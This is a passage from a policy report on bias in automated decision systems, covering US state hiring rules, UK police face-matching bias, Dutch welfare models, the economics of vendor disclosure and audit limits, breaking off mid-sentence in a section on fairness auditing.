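California has two sets of rules. The first, under its privacy law, also starts to apply to automated decisions on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that these rules cover only businesses above certain sizes, and only systems that make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This makes it harder for an employer to claim an exemption just by having someone click "approve" on every recommendation. But an employer whose reviewer meets this test is exempt even if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the system.

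Where these privacy rules apply, people get more than New York offers, because a business must let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. An employer can refuse both if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on this exception would be wise to test for bias but doesn't have to publish the results.

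The second set of rules, from California's civil rights regulator, has applied since October 2025. Under these rules, an employer can break the state's discrimination law by using an automated system with a discriminatory effect, and employers must keep records from such systems for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes state regulators' growing attention to these tools.

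Illinois also regulates bias directly. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal in a way that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group. Employers may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and must tell applicants and employees about any use of AI in these decisions. People can file a complaint with the state and eventually sue.

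| Rules | Must bias figures be public? | Do the rules themselves forbid a discriminatory effect? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes | No | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado | No | No | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| California, privacy | No | Only as a condition for refusing opt-outs and appeals in hiring | Start on 1 January 2027 for automated decisions |
| California, civil rights | No | Yes | In force since October 2025 |
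| Illinois | No | Yes | In force since January 2026 |

The differences in scope matter most in an ordinary case, where a recruiter reads every application and gives a tool's score the same weight as work experience. New York's law doesn't apply, because the score doesn't outweigh everything else. California's privacy rules don't apply either if the recruiter is competent and can disregard the score. Colorado's law probably does, because the score helps decide who gets the job. Illinois law and California's civil rights rules hold the employer responsible for a discriminatory effect, however the employer describes the recruiter's role.

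None of these states has tried to fix New York's model of public audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place, in a standard format, and keep the old ones. Wright and colleagues would define the tools by their purpose, to cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, and would also require figures for the human alternative. These changes would make missing audits much easier to spot, but employers would still fear lawsuits. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered employers protection for audits published under a local law.

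A ban on discriminatory effects has a similar weakness, because an employer may avoid testing its tool for fear of the results. California's civil rights rules partly address this by making it relevant in a discrimination case whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. An employer that found a low ratio and replaced the tool could cite the test in its defence, and an applicant suing an employer that never tested could point that out.

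## Do organisations correct a bias they already know about?

Tests or auditors had warned UK police chiefs and two Dutch cities about bias in their systems. Unlike an employer that never tests its hiring tool, they could not say they did not know. Records that later became public show how each responded.

### Face matching on the Police National Database

When UK police have an image of an unknown suspect, such as one from a doorbell camera, they can search for the face in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, buys the search software from the company Cognitec. The ministry's *Summary* (2025) puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month.

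As in NIST's tests, the software returns only photographs that score above a chosen similarity threshold. A blurred image of someone scores lower against their custody photograph than a sharp image would, so a low threshold helps to find the right person. But it also returns more strangers who look similar, so police get more false matches as well as more leads.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) measured both effects for the Home Office in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, mainly from acting and extras agencies, to search a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where anyone the software returned was a false match.

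| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the software returned a stranger in nearly 10% of searches for a Black woman who was not in the database, about a hundred times the rate for white women. That ratio is rough because the rates for white people rest on very few false matches, but the difference between white people and the other two groups is too large to be due to chance. False matches may be much more common when police use the software, because their database is about a hundred times as large as the one in the test.

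A stricter threshold makes false matches rarer for everyone, but it doesn't make the software better at telling Black women apart, and the false matches that remain are spread even more unevenly. It also makes the software miss more correct matches, and it misses them more often for some groups than others. At 0.90, the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

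A false match harms the stranger in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the doorbell image. That stranger usually belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for. The NPL estimated who would be wrongly ranked first if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of these people, though they account for about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, though they account for 69% of arrests. The real shares will differ because the test database held equal numbers from each group and the police database doesn't.

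### A correction that police reversed within weeks

The Home Office had signs of the problem by 2022, when its own tests of the software found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. It commissioned the NPL's tests in the winter of 2023. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal police documents to reconstruct what happened next.

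Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and one complaint was that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed its decision the next month.

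Whether the complaint was justified depends on how many of the lost leads had pointed to the right person. The NPL's results might seem to suggest that few did, since moving from 0.80 to 0.85 cost only 1.6 percentage points of correct matches. But they do not fit what happened in live use. If m is the share of searches in which the wanted person is in the database, then

share of searches with a match = m × (rate of finding the right person) + (1 − m) × (false-match rate)

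No value of m, combined with any two of the overall rates that the NPL measured, produces a fall from 56% to 14%. Real searches must therefore differ from the NPL's test in some way, and there are two likely explanations. Images from the street are poorer than the volunteers' photographs, so the stricter setting may have discarded many correct matches. In that case the police gave up real help in solving crimes. The police database is also far larger, so many of the original leads may have pointed to the wrong people, and losing them would have saved officers' time. Both explanations may be partly true, and the figures of 56% and 14% aren't enough to distinguish between them.

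The chiefs could also have chosen a threshold between the old and new ones, which would have kept some of the lost leads and removed some of the false ones. Pete Fussey, a professor who used to review the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists what threshold is now in use, but the Home Office's summary suggests that it is about 0.80 or lower. The summary gives the rate of finding the right person as "over 99%" at the setting police use, and in the NPL's test the software reached that rate only at those thresholds, where the gaps between groups are large. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March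 2026 returned at least one possible match, a figure it attributes to the police inspectorate. Some of those searches may have used other databases, but a figure so far above 14% also suggests that police had not restored the stricter setting.

### Who was told, and when

The public learned of the bias on 4 December 2025, more than a year after the chiefs did. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, or some 300,000 a year. The Home Office released the NPL's report alongside plans to expand the use of face matching.

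The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had heard about the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies about how they used data. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the regulator was pressing forces to follow its recommendations on the technology.

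The association of elected police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, complained that people had known about the failures without telling the communities affected. It said policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework", in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

Responsibility for the threshold was also split between the Home Office and the police. The Home Office bought the software and commissioned the tests, but it does not issue guidance on thresholds, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. That left the police, who wanted the leads, to choose the threshold.

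### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office says the software never decides anything. A trained operator looks at each potential match, and an investigating officer then reviews it. Police must treat a match as intelligence, a lead that needs other evidence before anyone acts on it. The police reissued their training on these checks in response to the NPL's findings. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the technology.

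Officers who review the matches can catch some mistakes, but false matches are hard to spot here. The software searches 19 million faces for the ones most like the suspect, so a false match will often be a close lookalike. The NPL tested only the software, so it did not measure how many false matches the officers would have rejected.

The inspectorate's findings, reported in November 2026, weaken the defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, means searching images after an event). Some did not look for enough supporting evidence, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that forces had kept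 custody photographs they should have deleted. A false match could therefore make suspects of people whose faces should not have been in the database.

As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* quotes the commissioners' view that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". The lack of reports is also weak evidence of safety. According to CaraComp's account of the inspection, police do not always log their searches, so a person might never learn that a false match led officers to question them. Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people have been questioned because of a false match.

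### Is the replacement in use?

In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia and would test it in operation early in 2026. The NPL found a range of thresholds at which the algorithm identified every volunteer correctly and made no false matches for any group, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Police would not have to choose between finding suspects and treating groups equally, at least on the test photographs.

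Police forces are still waiting for the new algorithm. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says they will be able to start introducing it "from next year", by which time police chiefs will have known about the bias for more than two years.

Upgrading the software may have been a quicker fix. Police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the company had since released version 5.9. Newer versions had done better in the US government's tests, but those results don't show how much of the bias an upgrade would have removed from British searches.

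### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to deal with bias before its welfare AI system affected anyone. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), after the city gave them unusually full access to its models and results.

Smart Check was a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate for possible fraud or error. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so a caseworker can see what raised an applicant's score. The city published its methods, took advice from outside experts, and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who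 opposed the project.

The first version was biased despite these precautions. When the city tested it on past cases, it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In the usual form of this technique, each case gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(result) / P(group and result)

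Suppose 30% of the people in the old cases were migrants, and investigators found a problem in 50% of all cases but in 60% of the migrants' cases. A migrant's case with a problem would get a weight of (0.3 × 0.5)/(0.3 × 0.6) = 0.83, and one without a problem would get (0.3 × 0.5)/(0.3 × 0.4) = 1.25. In the weighted data, migrants and everyone else have problems equally often, so the model is less likely to treat facts associated with migration as signs of fraud.

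On the past cases, reweighting largely removed the difference. But when the city piloted the model on real applications in 2023, a new bias appeared, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants and women more often than men. The journalists' analysis found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city's documents had not mentioned.

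The reversal may have happened because the new applicants differed from the people in the old cases. Reweighting balances the data a model learns from but doesn't guarantee equal error rates among later applicants. Some of the change could also be due to chance, since a pilot produces a limited number of wrongful flags to compare.

Smart Check also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at its main purpose, finding the applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it in late 2023. This spared applicants from the model's errors but returned them to the judgement of caseworkers, who can also be biased.

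### Rotterdam's risk scores

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model to give its welfare recipients risk scores, which helped officials choose whom to investigate. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the recipients.

Rotterdam's independent audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city suspended it that year. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and its training data from the city and, with *Wired*, published an analysis in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Because the journalists could run the model, they could change one fact about an imaginary person and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch each raised it.

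The journalists explained the bias in much more detail than the auditors had, but they published two years after the suspension, so their work could not have caused it. Before the suspension, the city had used the model for about four years to help choose people to investigate.

### Why the outcomes differed

The makers of face analysis software fixed their products after Gender Shades, the two Dutch cities withdrew their systems, and the UK police kept using a system they knew was biased. These few cases are known because records became public, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs, but they suggest some reasons why the organisations responded differently.

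The most obvious difference is how much each organisation had to give up to correct the bias. The face analysis companies could reduce it and also make their products more accurate. Amsterdam gave up a model that had not helped it. The police were asked to give up three-quarters of the searches that produced a lead, and they had little to replace them with while they waited for a new algorithm. Amsterdam's decision looks less impressive in this comparison, because the city never had to choose between fairness and a working model in its pilot.

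Some of the people affected by the errors also had more chance to object than others. Amsterdam's welfare recipients had representatives who knew about Smart Check before the pilot began. Someone whose custody photograph comes up in a search normally doesn't know the search happened. But when the police forces themselves lost leads, they complained within weeks.

In Amsterdam the developers worked under public scrutiny, and in Rotterdam an independent auditor could examine the model and publish its criticism. In the UK, the chiefs could reverse the correction without first explaining themselves to the regulator, the commissioners or the public. Public authorities there have a legal duty to have "due regard" to equality, but this does not necessarily require them to remove a bias.

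The British government now plans a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using a technology. The NPL had already done such a test before the chiefs reversed their decision. The new law would have made a difference in 2024 only if the watchdog had received the results and could have challenged the choice of threshold.

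## Why do vendors conceal bias, and when is secrecy justified?

British police chiefs knew about bias in police face matching more than a year before the public did. According to a well-known argument in economics, a company selling software in a competitive market should find it harder to keep such a secret. If buyers read silence as bad news, every seller except the worst does better by disclosing. Sanford Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

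### Why silence should give a vendor away

Suppose many vendors sell hiring software, and each knows how fair its product is on a scale from 0 to 1. Buyers pay more for a fairer product. They can check any figure a vendor publishes, but they can't measure fairness themselves.

If nobody published anything, buyers would assume that every product was average, at 0.5. Every vendor above 0.5 would therefore gain by publishing its figure. Buyers would then realise that the silent vendors were all below 0.5, and would value their products at about 0.25. Vendors between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by publishing too, which would lower buyers' estimate for the rest to about 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst vendor has nothing to gain from publishing.

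Voluntary disclosure works only if buyers are suspicious enough when a vendor reveals nothing. In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had some players decide whether to reveal a number to others, who then guessed it. When a player revealed nothing, the others tended to guess too high, so players with low numbers gained by hiding them.

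Disclosure also depends on buyers caring about fairness, and the people harmed by a system's errors are often not the ones who buy it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) give the example of PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen. Depending on the type of crime, between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false alarms. They argue that a police department will complain about missed crimes but not about false alarms, and that the people affected by false alarms have no say. A vendor in such a market loses few sales by keeping its error rates secret.

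### When buyers can't tell who has tested

The argument also assumes that every vendor knows how fair its product is. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some sellers have no information to disclose, a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

Suppose fairness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share p of vendors has tested for it. A tested vendor publishes its result only if that is better than what buyers assume about a silent vendor. Call that assumed value v. The silent vendors are then a mixture. Untested vendors make up a share 1 − p of the market, with an average fairness of 1/2. Tested vendors with results below v make up a share pv, with an average of v/2. If buyers judge the mixture correctly,

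v = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pv × v/2] / [(1 − p) + pv]

which simplifies to

pv² + 2(1 − p)v − (1 − p) = 0

The solution depends on how many vendors have tested.

| Vendors that have tested | Tested vendors stay silent below | Share of all vendors that are silent | Share of silent vendors hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

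When half the vendors have tested their products, one that scored 0.1 can hide the result and sell its product as if it had scored 0.41. This hurts the vendors that never tested, because their products average 0.5 but buyers also value them at 0.41. As testing becomes more common, buyers grow more suspicious of silence, and fewer vendors can benefit from hiding a bad score. But even when 99% have tested, the worst 9% of them still hide their results.

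Similarly, when an employer in New York doesn't post an audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or the law doesn't cover it.

One remedy is to make every vendor state truthfully whether it has tested. Buyers could then distinguish vendors with no results from those withholding them, and unravelling would start again. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) showed that requiring vendors to publish any results they have can discourage testing. Buyers who trust the rule will believe that a silent vendor has no results, so a vendor can avoid publishing bad results by not testing. To prevent this, the rule has to require testing as well as publication.

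### When it is safer not to know

The law can add to this temptation. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 30% chance that its product is biased. If it is, the vendor expects lawsuits to cost $200,000, or $350,000 if its own records prove that it knew. A repair would cost $500,000. Ignoring the price of the test itself, the vendor's expected costs are:

- $60,000 if it doesn't test (0.3 × $200,000)
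- $105,000 if it tests and leaves any bias in place (0.3 × $350,000)
- $150,000 if it tests and repairs any bias (0.3 × $500,000)

The cheapest choice is not to test. Suppose courts treated the failure to test as negligence, raising the expected cost of lawsuits over an untested, biased product to $700,000. Not testing would then cost $210,000 on average, so the vendor would test. But if the vendor found a bias, it would still not repair the product, because leaving the bias in place would cost $350,000, which is less than the repair. To get the product repaired, the law must make both not testing and leaving a known bias in place more expensive than the repair.

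The figures are invented, but US employment law does treat employers who know about bias differently from those who don't. Applicants can win a case over a discriminatory effect without proving that the employer intended it, but they must prove intent to get punitive damages. Test results that the employer saw and ignored could help them prove it.

Congress addressed this problem for lenders in 1996. If a lender voluntarily tests itself for discrimination and corrects what it finds, people suing it generally can't obtain the results. The protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending in pairs of testers who pose as borrowers. It doesn't cover a statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how a lender would usually check an algorithm. The protection encourages testing by keeping the results secret, but this prevents borrowers from using them to choose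 a fairer lender. California's civil rights rules encourage testing in another way, by letting an employer cite its tests in its defence.

### Amazon, Facebook and IntelliVision

In 2014 Amazon began building a program to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters revealed the project in October 2018, based on interviews with five people familiar with it. The program had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the program was not rating applicants for technical jobs neutrally. Its engineers stopped the program from penalising those terms, but they could not be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

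Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters' sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. On either account, Amazon found a bias in the tool and abandoned it, which is a better response than most in this report. But for about three years, other employers building or buying similar tools could not learn from its failure. Amazon had no reason to tell them, since nobody outside the company knew there were results to ask for.

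Facebook stopped its researchers from learning more about a possible bias. In July 2020 NBC News reported that Facebook researchers had studied proposed rules for automatically removing Instagram accounts. They found the rules were about 50% more likely to disable accounts of US users whose activity suggested they were Black than of those whose activity suggested they were white. According to current and former employees, managers told the researchers not to share the findings with colleagues or do any more research on racial bias in the removal system. Instagram then adopted a slightly different version of the rules and did not let the researchers test it.

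Facebook said the researchers' methods were flawed and that it wanted a consistent, company-wide approach to studying race. The first objection has some merit, because the researchers had to guess users' race from their behaviour and may have guessed wrong. But a better study would have resolved that objection, and by forbidding further research, Facebook left itself unable to say whether the rules it adopted were biased.

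IntelliVision, which makes face recognition software for home security products, advertised that its software had "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of deceiving its customers by making this claim without adequate evidence. The FTC also said that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, although it advertised millions of faces. The company agreed to a settlement that bars it from making such claims without reliable tests.

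Unravelling works only if vendors can't safely lie, so cases like this one support voluntary disclosure. But the FTC acted against a false statement, and it would have had no basis for this case if IntelliVision had sold the same software without mentioning bias. A cautious company might therefore conclude that it is best to say nothing.

### What AI companies choose to publish

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows how much companies disclose when disclosure is mostly voluntary. A company gets one point for each of 100 facts it makes public about its main model, such as the sources of its training data or the outsiders who tested the model for risks. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies, and the average fell from 58 to about 40.

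The two averages are not directly comparable. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. The index also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

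Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs stopped reporting how much data it had trained on, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74% in 2024. Lower participation also reduces transparency scores, because a company's own report can reveal facts that the researchers could not have found.

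Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest.

| Main customers | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon | 68 |
| Both | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, xAI | 30 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 23 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, so it asks for evidence before buying. Grossman and Milgrom had such buyers in mind. All four companies that sell to businesses wrote their own reports, which inflates their lead, but Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote theirs and average only 36. The evidence is still thin because Amazon scored just 39, so the difference comes from the other three companies. In addition, one company that refused to take part said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies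 that sell to businesses.

Companies also disclosed capabilities more readily than risks. Twelve of the 13 reported tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits. The index counts bias as one risk among many, so it can't show how many companies have tested for bias and withheld the results. Even a published score may not help buyers much. IBM reported a score of 0.85 for its model on a discrimination test where higher is better, but buyers can't judge that score without rival models' scores on the same test.

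### Would people cheat an open system?

Companies rarely say that they are keeping a system secret to avoid embarrassment. They are more likely to say that people would game it, meaning that they would make themselves look more deserving than they are. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
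2. The disclosure is about something that people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves their score without making them more deserving.

Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are committed to community service, and its software screens CVs for volunteering. If the software requires only ten hours in total, applicants who learn the rule can meet it in a weekend. If it requires ten hours a week over five years, hardly anyone will do that just to get the job, so the rule is both harder to game and a more accurate test of commitment.

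Much of the information outsiders would want about bias fails the second condition. People can't change their age or criminal record, or control which data the vendor trained on. Learning that a hiring tool wrongly rejects 40% of qualified women doesn't help anyone cheat it.

Secrecy can be justified when disclosure would help people evade or game a system. Watching the building where a gang meets is a very accurate way to identify its members until they learn that the police are watching. A social media feed is also easier to game than a loan decision, because a spammer can run thousands of accounts and test every rule the company publishes.

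People can also use their knowledge of a system to correct its mistakes. A woman who knew that Amazon's program marked down CVs containing the word "women's" could have left it off hers, and the program would have scored her more accurately. She shouldn't have had to hide it, but keeping the penalty secret would have left the error in place. Disclosure might also lead other applicants to take a course and become better qualified.

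Secrecy can even make a system less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, studies systems whose designers expect people to adjust their behaviour. For example, suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true credit score is at least 60, and knows that anyone can easily add up to 10 points, so it sets the cut-off at 70. If the lender publishes the cut-off, it makes no mistakes, because everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach 70 and nobody else can. If it keeps the cut-off secret, borrowers might guess from their friends' experience that it is 65. Those with scores from 60 to 64 would then raise them only to 65, those with scores from 65 to 69 would do nothing, and the lender would reject all of these creditworthy people. Ghalme and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the "price of opacity".

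Qiaochu Wang and colleagues found another way openness can help in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2022). In their model, a company judges people partly by traits that make them better at the job and partly by traits that only correlate with being good at it. Once the company publishes its method, everyone can copy the second kind, so those traits no longer help predict who is good at the job. The company then has to give more weight to the traits that improve performance, and people have more reason to work on them. In some cases the predictions become more accurate, even when the superficial traits are very easy to copy. But the people judged are not always better off, since they may spend effort just to keep up with each other.

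Neither paper measured how real applicants respond to a commercial system. Ghalme's result also depends on the designer correctly predicting people's behaviour. If borrowers could add 20 points to their scores, publishing a cut-off of 70 would let in people with true scores as low as 50. In these models, openness does not always make a system less accurate, but a vendor could still show that it would for a particular product.

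### Are trade secrets a good reason?

Vendors also argue that competitors would copy anything they disclosed. A rival that can use a method without paying to develop it can charge less, which gives companies less reason to invest in better methods. Anthropic declined to disclose information for 27 of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators, saying it was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons. For example, it said that figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models, and that details about training data could help someone tamper with that data.

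IBM shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. It scored every available point for describing the data, labour and computing power behind its model. According to Stanford HAI, only IBM explained its training data in enough detail for others to reproduce it and gave outsiders such as auditors access to it. But IBM estimated that the model cost about $10 million in total, so it had much less to lose than the developers of the most advanced models.

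In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler criticises courts for letting vendors withhold evidence from criminal defendants. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's methods unfairly, and a defendant's expert is not a competitor. A judge can order the expert to keep the information confidential, as judges do in business disputes. Wexler has also written about Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an almost perfect record of rehabilitation. A parole board turned him down after COMPAS gave him a high risk score. He found a mistake in one of the answers used to calculate the score, but he could not show how much it mattered because the vendor kept the weights secret.

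Cofone and Strandburg go further and doubt that secrecy does much for innovation in systems that judge people. If a government commissions a system, the contract already pays for its development. For most products, trade secrecy lasts only until a competitor reverse-engineers the product or invents it independently, which tends to take longer for products that were expensive to develop. A competitor can't reverse-engineer a hiring system whose decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants, and may have no access to similar data. The system's owner may have collected that data cheaply through its ordinary business, so secrecy can protect the system for much longer than the owner's investment justifies.

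Buyers often can't judge the quality of AI systems even after using them. An employer that uses one for hiring sees how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. If secrecy stops buyers from finding out how good a system is, the most profitable product may be the cheapest to make or the best advertised, and companies have little reason to make theirs fairer.

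Their case is weaker, as they partly accept, for a product that a company develops at its own expense and sells to many customers. For these products, they favour limited or delayed disclosure, or other ways to reward the developer. There is also a legal obstacle to their case. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses information after promising to keep it confidential. This complicates their claim that a disclosure required by the government is never an actionable violation of trade secret law. The government is less likely to owe compensation if the law tells companies about the disclosure before they submit anything.

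Vendors have a much weaker case for keeping bias figures secret than for keeping code or weights secret. A competitor can't build a hiring system just by knowing that another company's product wrongly rejects more women than men. It could use the figure in its advertising, and the vendor might lose customers, but disclosure is supposed to make companies compete on fairness.

### Uneven errors as a reason to look further

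Cofone and Strandburg use this difference to propose that vendors and deployers of important systems routinely publish each group's selection rate and how often the system makes each kind of mistake for each group, such as refusing someone who deserved a loan or approving someone who could not repay it. They would also have to explain how they measured these rates. Cofone and Strandburg argue that neither disclosure raises a legitimate concern about gaming or trade secrets.

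If a system's errors are uneven across groups, the company would legally have to disclose more unless it could show why it shouldn't. A system that is wrong in 10% of all cases could be right 97% of the time for one group and only 65% of the time for a smaller one. Errors can also be uneven when two groups have the same number of them, if most of one group's errors help its members and most of the other's hurt them.

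How much more a company should disclose would depend on the product and the audience. A company with a very accurate system could keep most details from its competitors, at least for a time. One with a very inaccurate system would have to disclose almost everything, because the system has little worth copying and outsiders might help improve it. The public might see where the training data came from and whom it represents, while an oversight body could examine details that applicants might exploit if they were public. Some companies could publish their code with the sensitive parts removed.

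The proposal also covers the vendors in Dye's model that say they have no results. Cofone and Strandburg treat missing error figures as a warning sign, and suggest that regulators might ban a system until its designer supplies them. A vendor could then no longer benefit from not testing. Where nobody can know the right decision, as with most rejected job applicants, the company would still have to publish its selection rates, and a large gap between groups could be enough to require further disclosure.

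No country has adopted the whole scheme, and its trigger would often apply to companies that had not been careless. As the COMPAS dispute showed, when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that indicates the same risk in both will usually produce different false-positive rates. A company could justify the difference this way, but regulators might receive the same explanation for nearly every risk score and have to decide each time whether it was good enough.

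The trigger could also miss a serious bias. Cofone and Strandburg say one can reasonably conclude that a system is unbiased if its errors are the same for each group, but this conclusion depends on what counts as an error. If Optum had published its hospital algorithm's errors in predicting cost, they would have looked about even for Black and white patients, and the bias would have stayed hidden. A vendor should therefore have to publish what its system predicts alongside the error rates, so that a doctor or patient could ask whether cost was a fair measure of who needed help.

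## Can a vendor pass an audit and still run a biased system?

Requiring vendors to publish their error rates helps only if the rates describe the system in use. An audit can get those rates wrong even when nobody cheats, because it tests a limited number of cases.

### Errors due to chance

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring system on n men and n women, and the system selects about half of each. The 95% margin of error on the gap between the two selection rates is

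1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

The margin is about ±0.20 with 50 people in each group and about ±0.04 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

If the true gap is 0.10, roughly one in six of the smaller audits will show no gap or a gap in the opposite direction. A vendor that commissioned five such audits on fresh samples would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one result like that. It could then publish the best result and withhold the others, without altering any answers.

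The margin of error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. For an audit of 1,000 people split evenly between two groups, it is about ±0.06, but if only 80 of them are in the smaller group, it grows to about ±0.11.

### Changing the system after the audit

A vendor can also answer an audit truthfully and then deploy a different model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room this leaves for bias. In their analysis, the auditor checks B cases from a fixed list of people. The vendor must keep its answers in those cases but can change all the others. However well the auditor chooses the cases, the demographic parity difference (the gap in selection rates) can grow by at least

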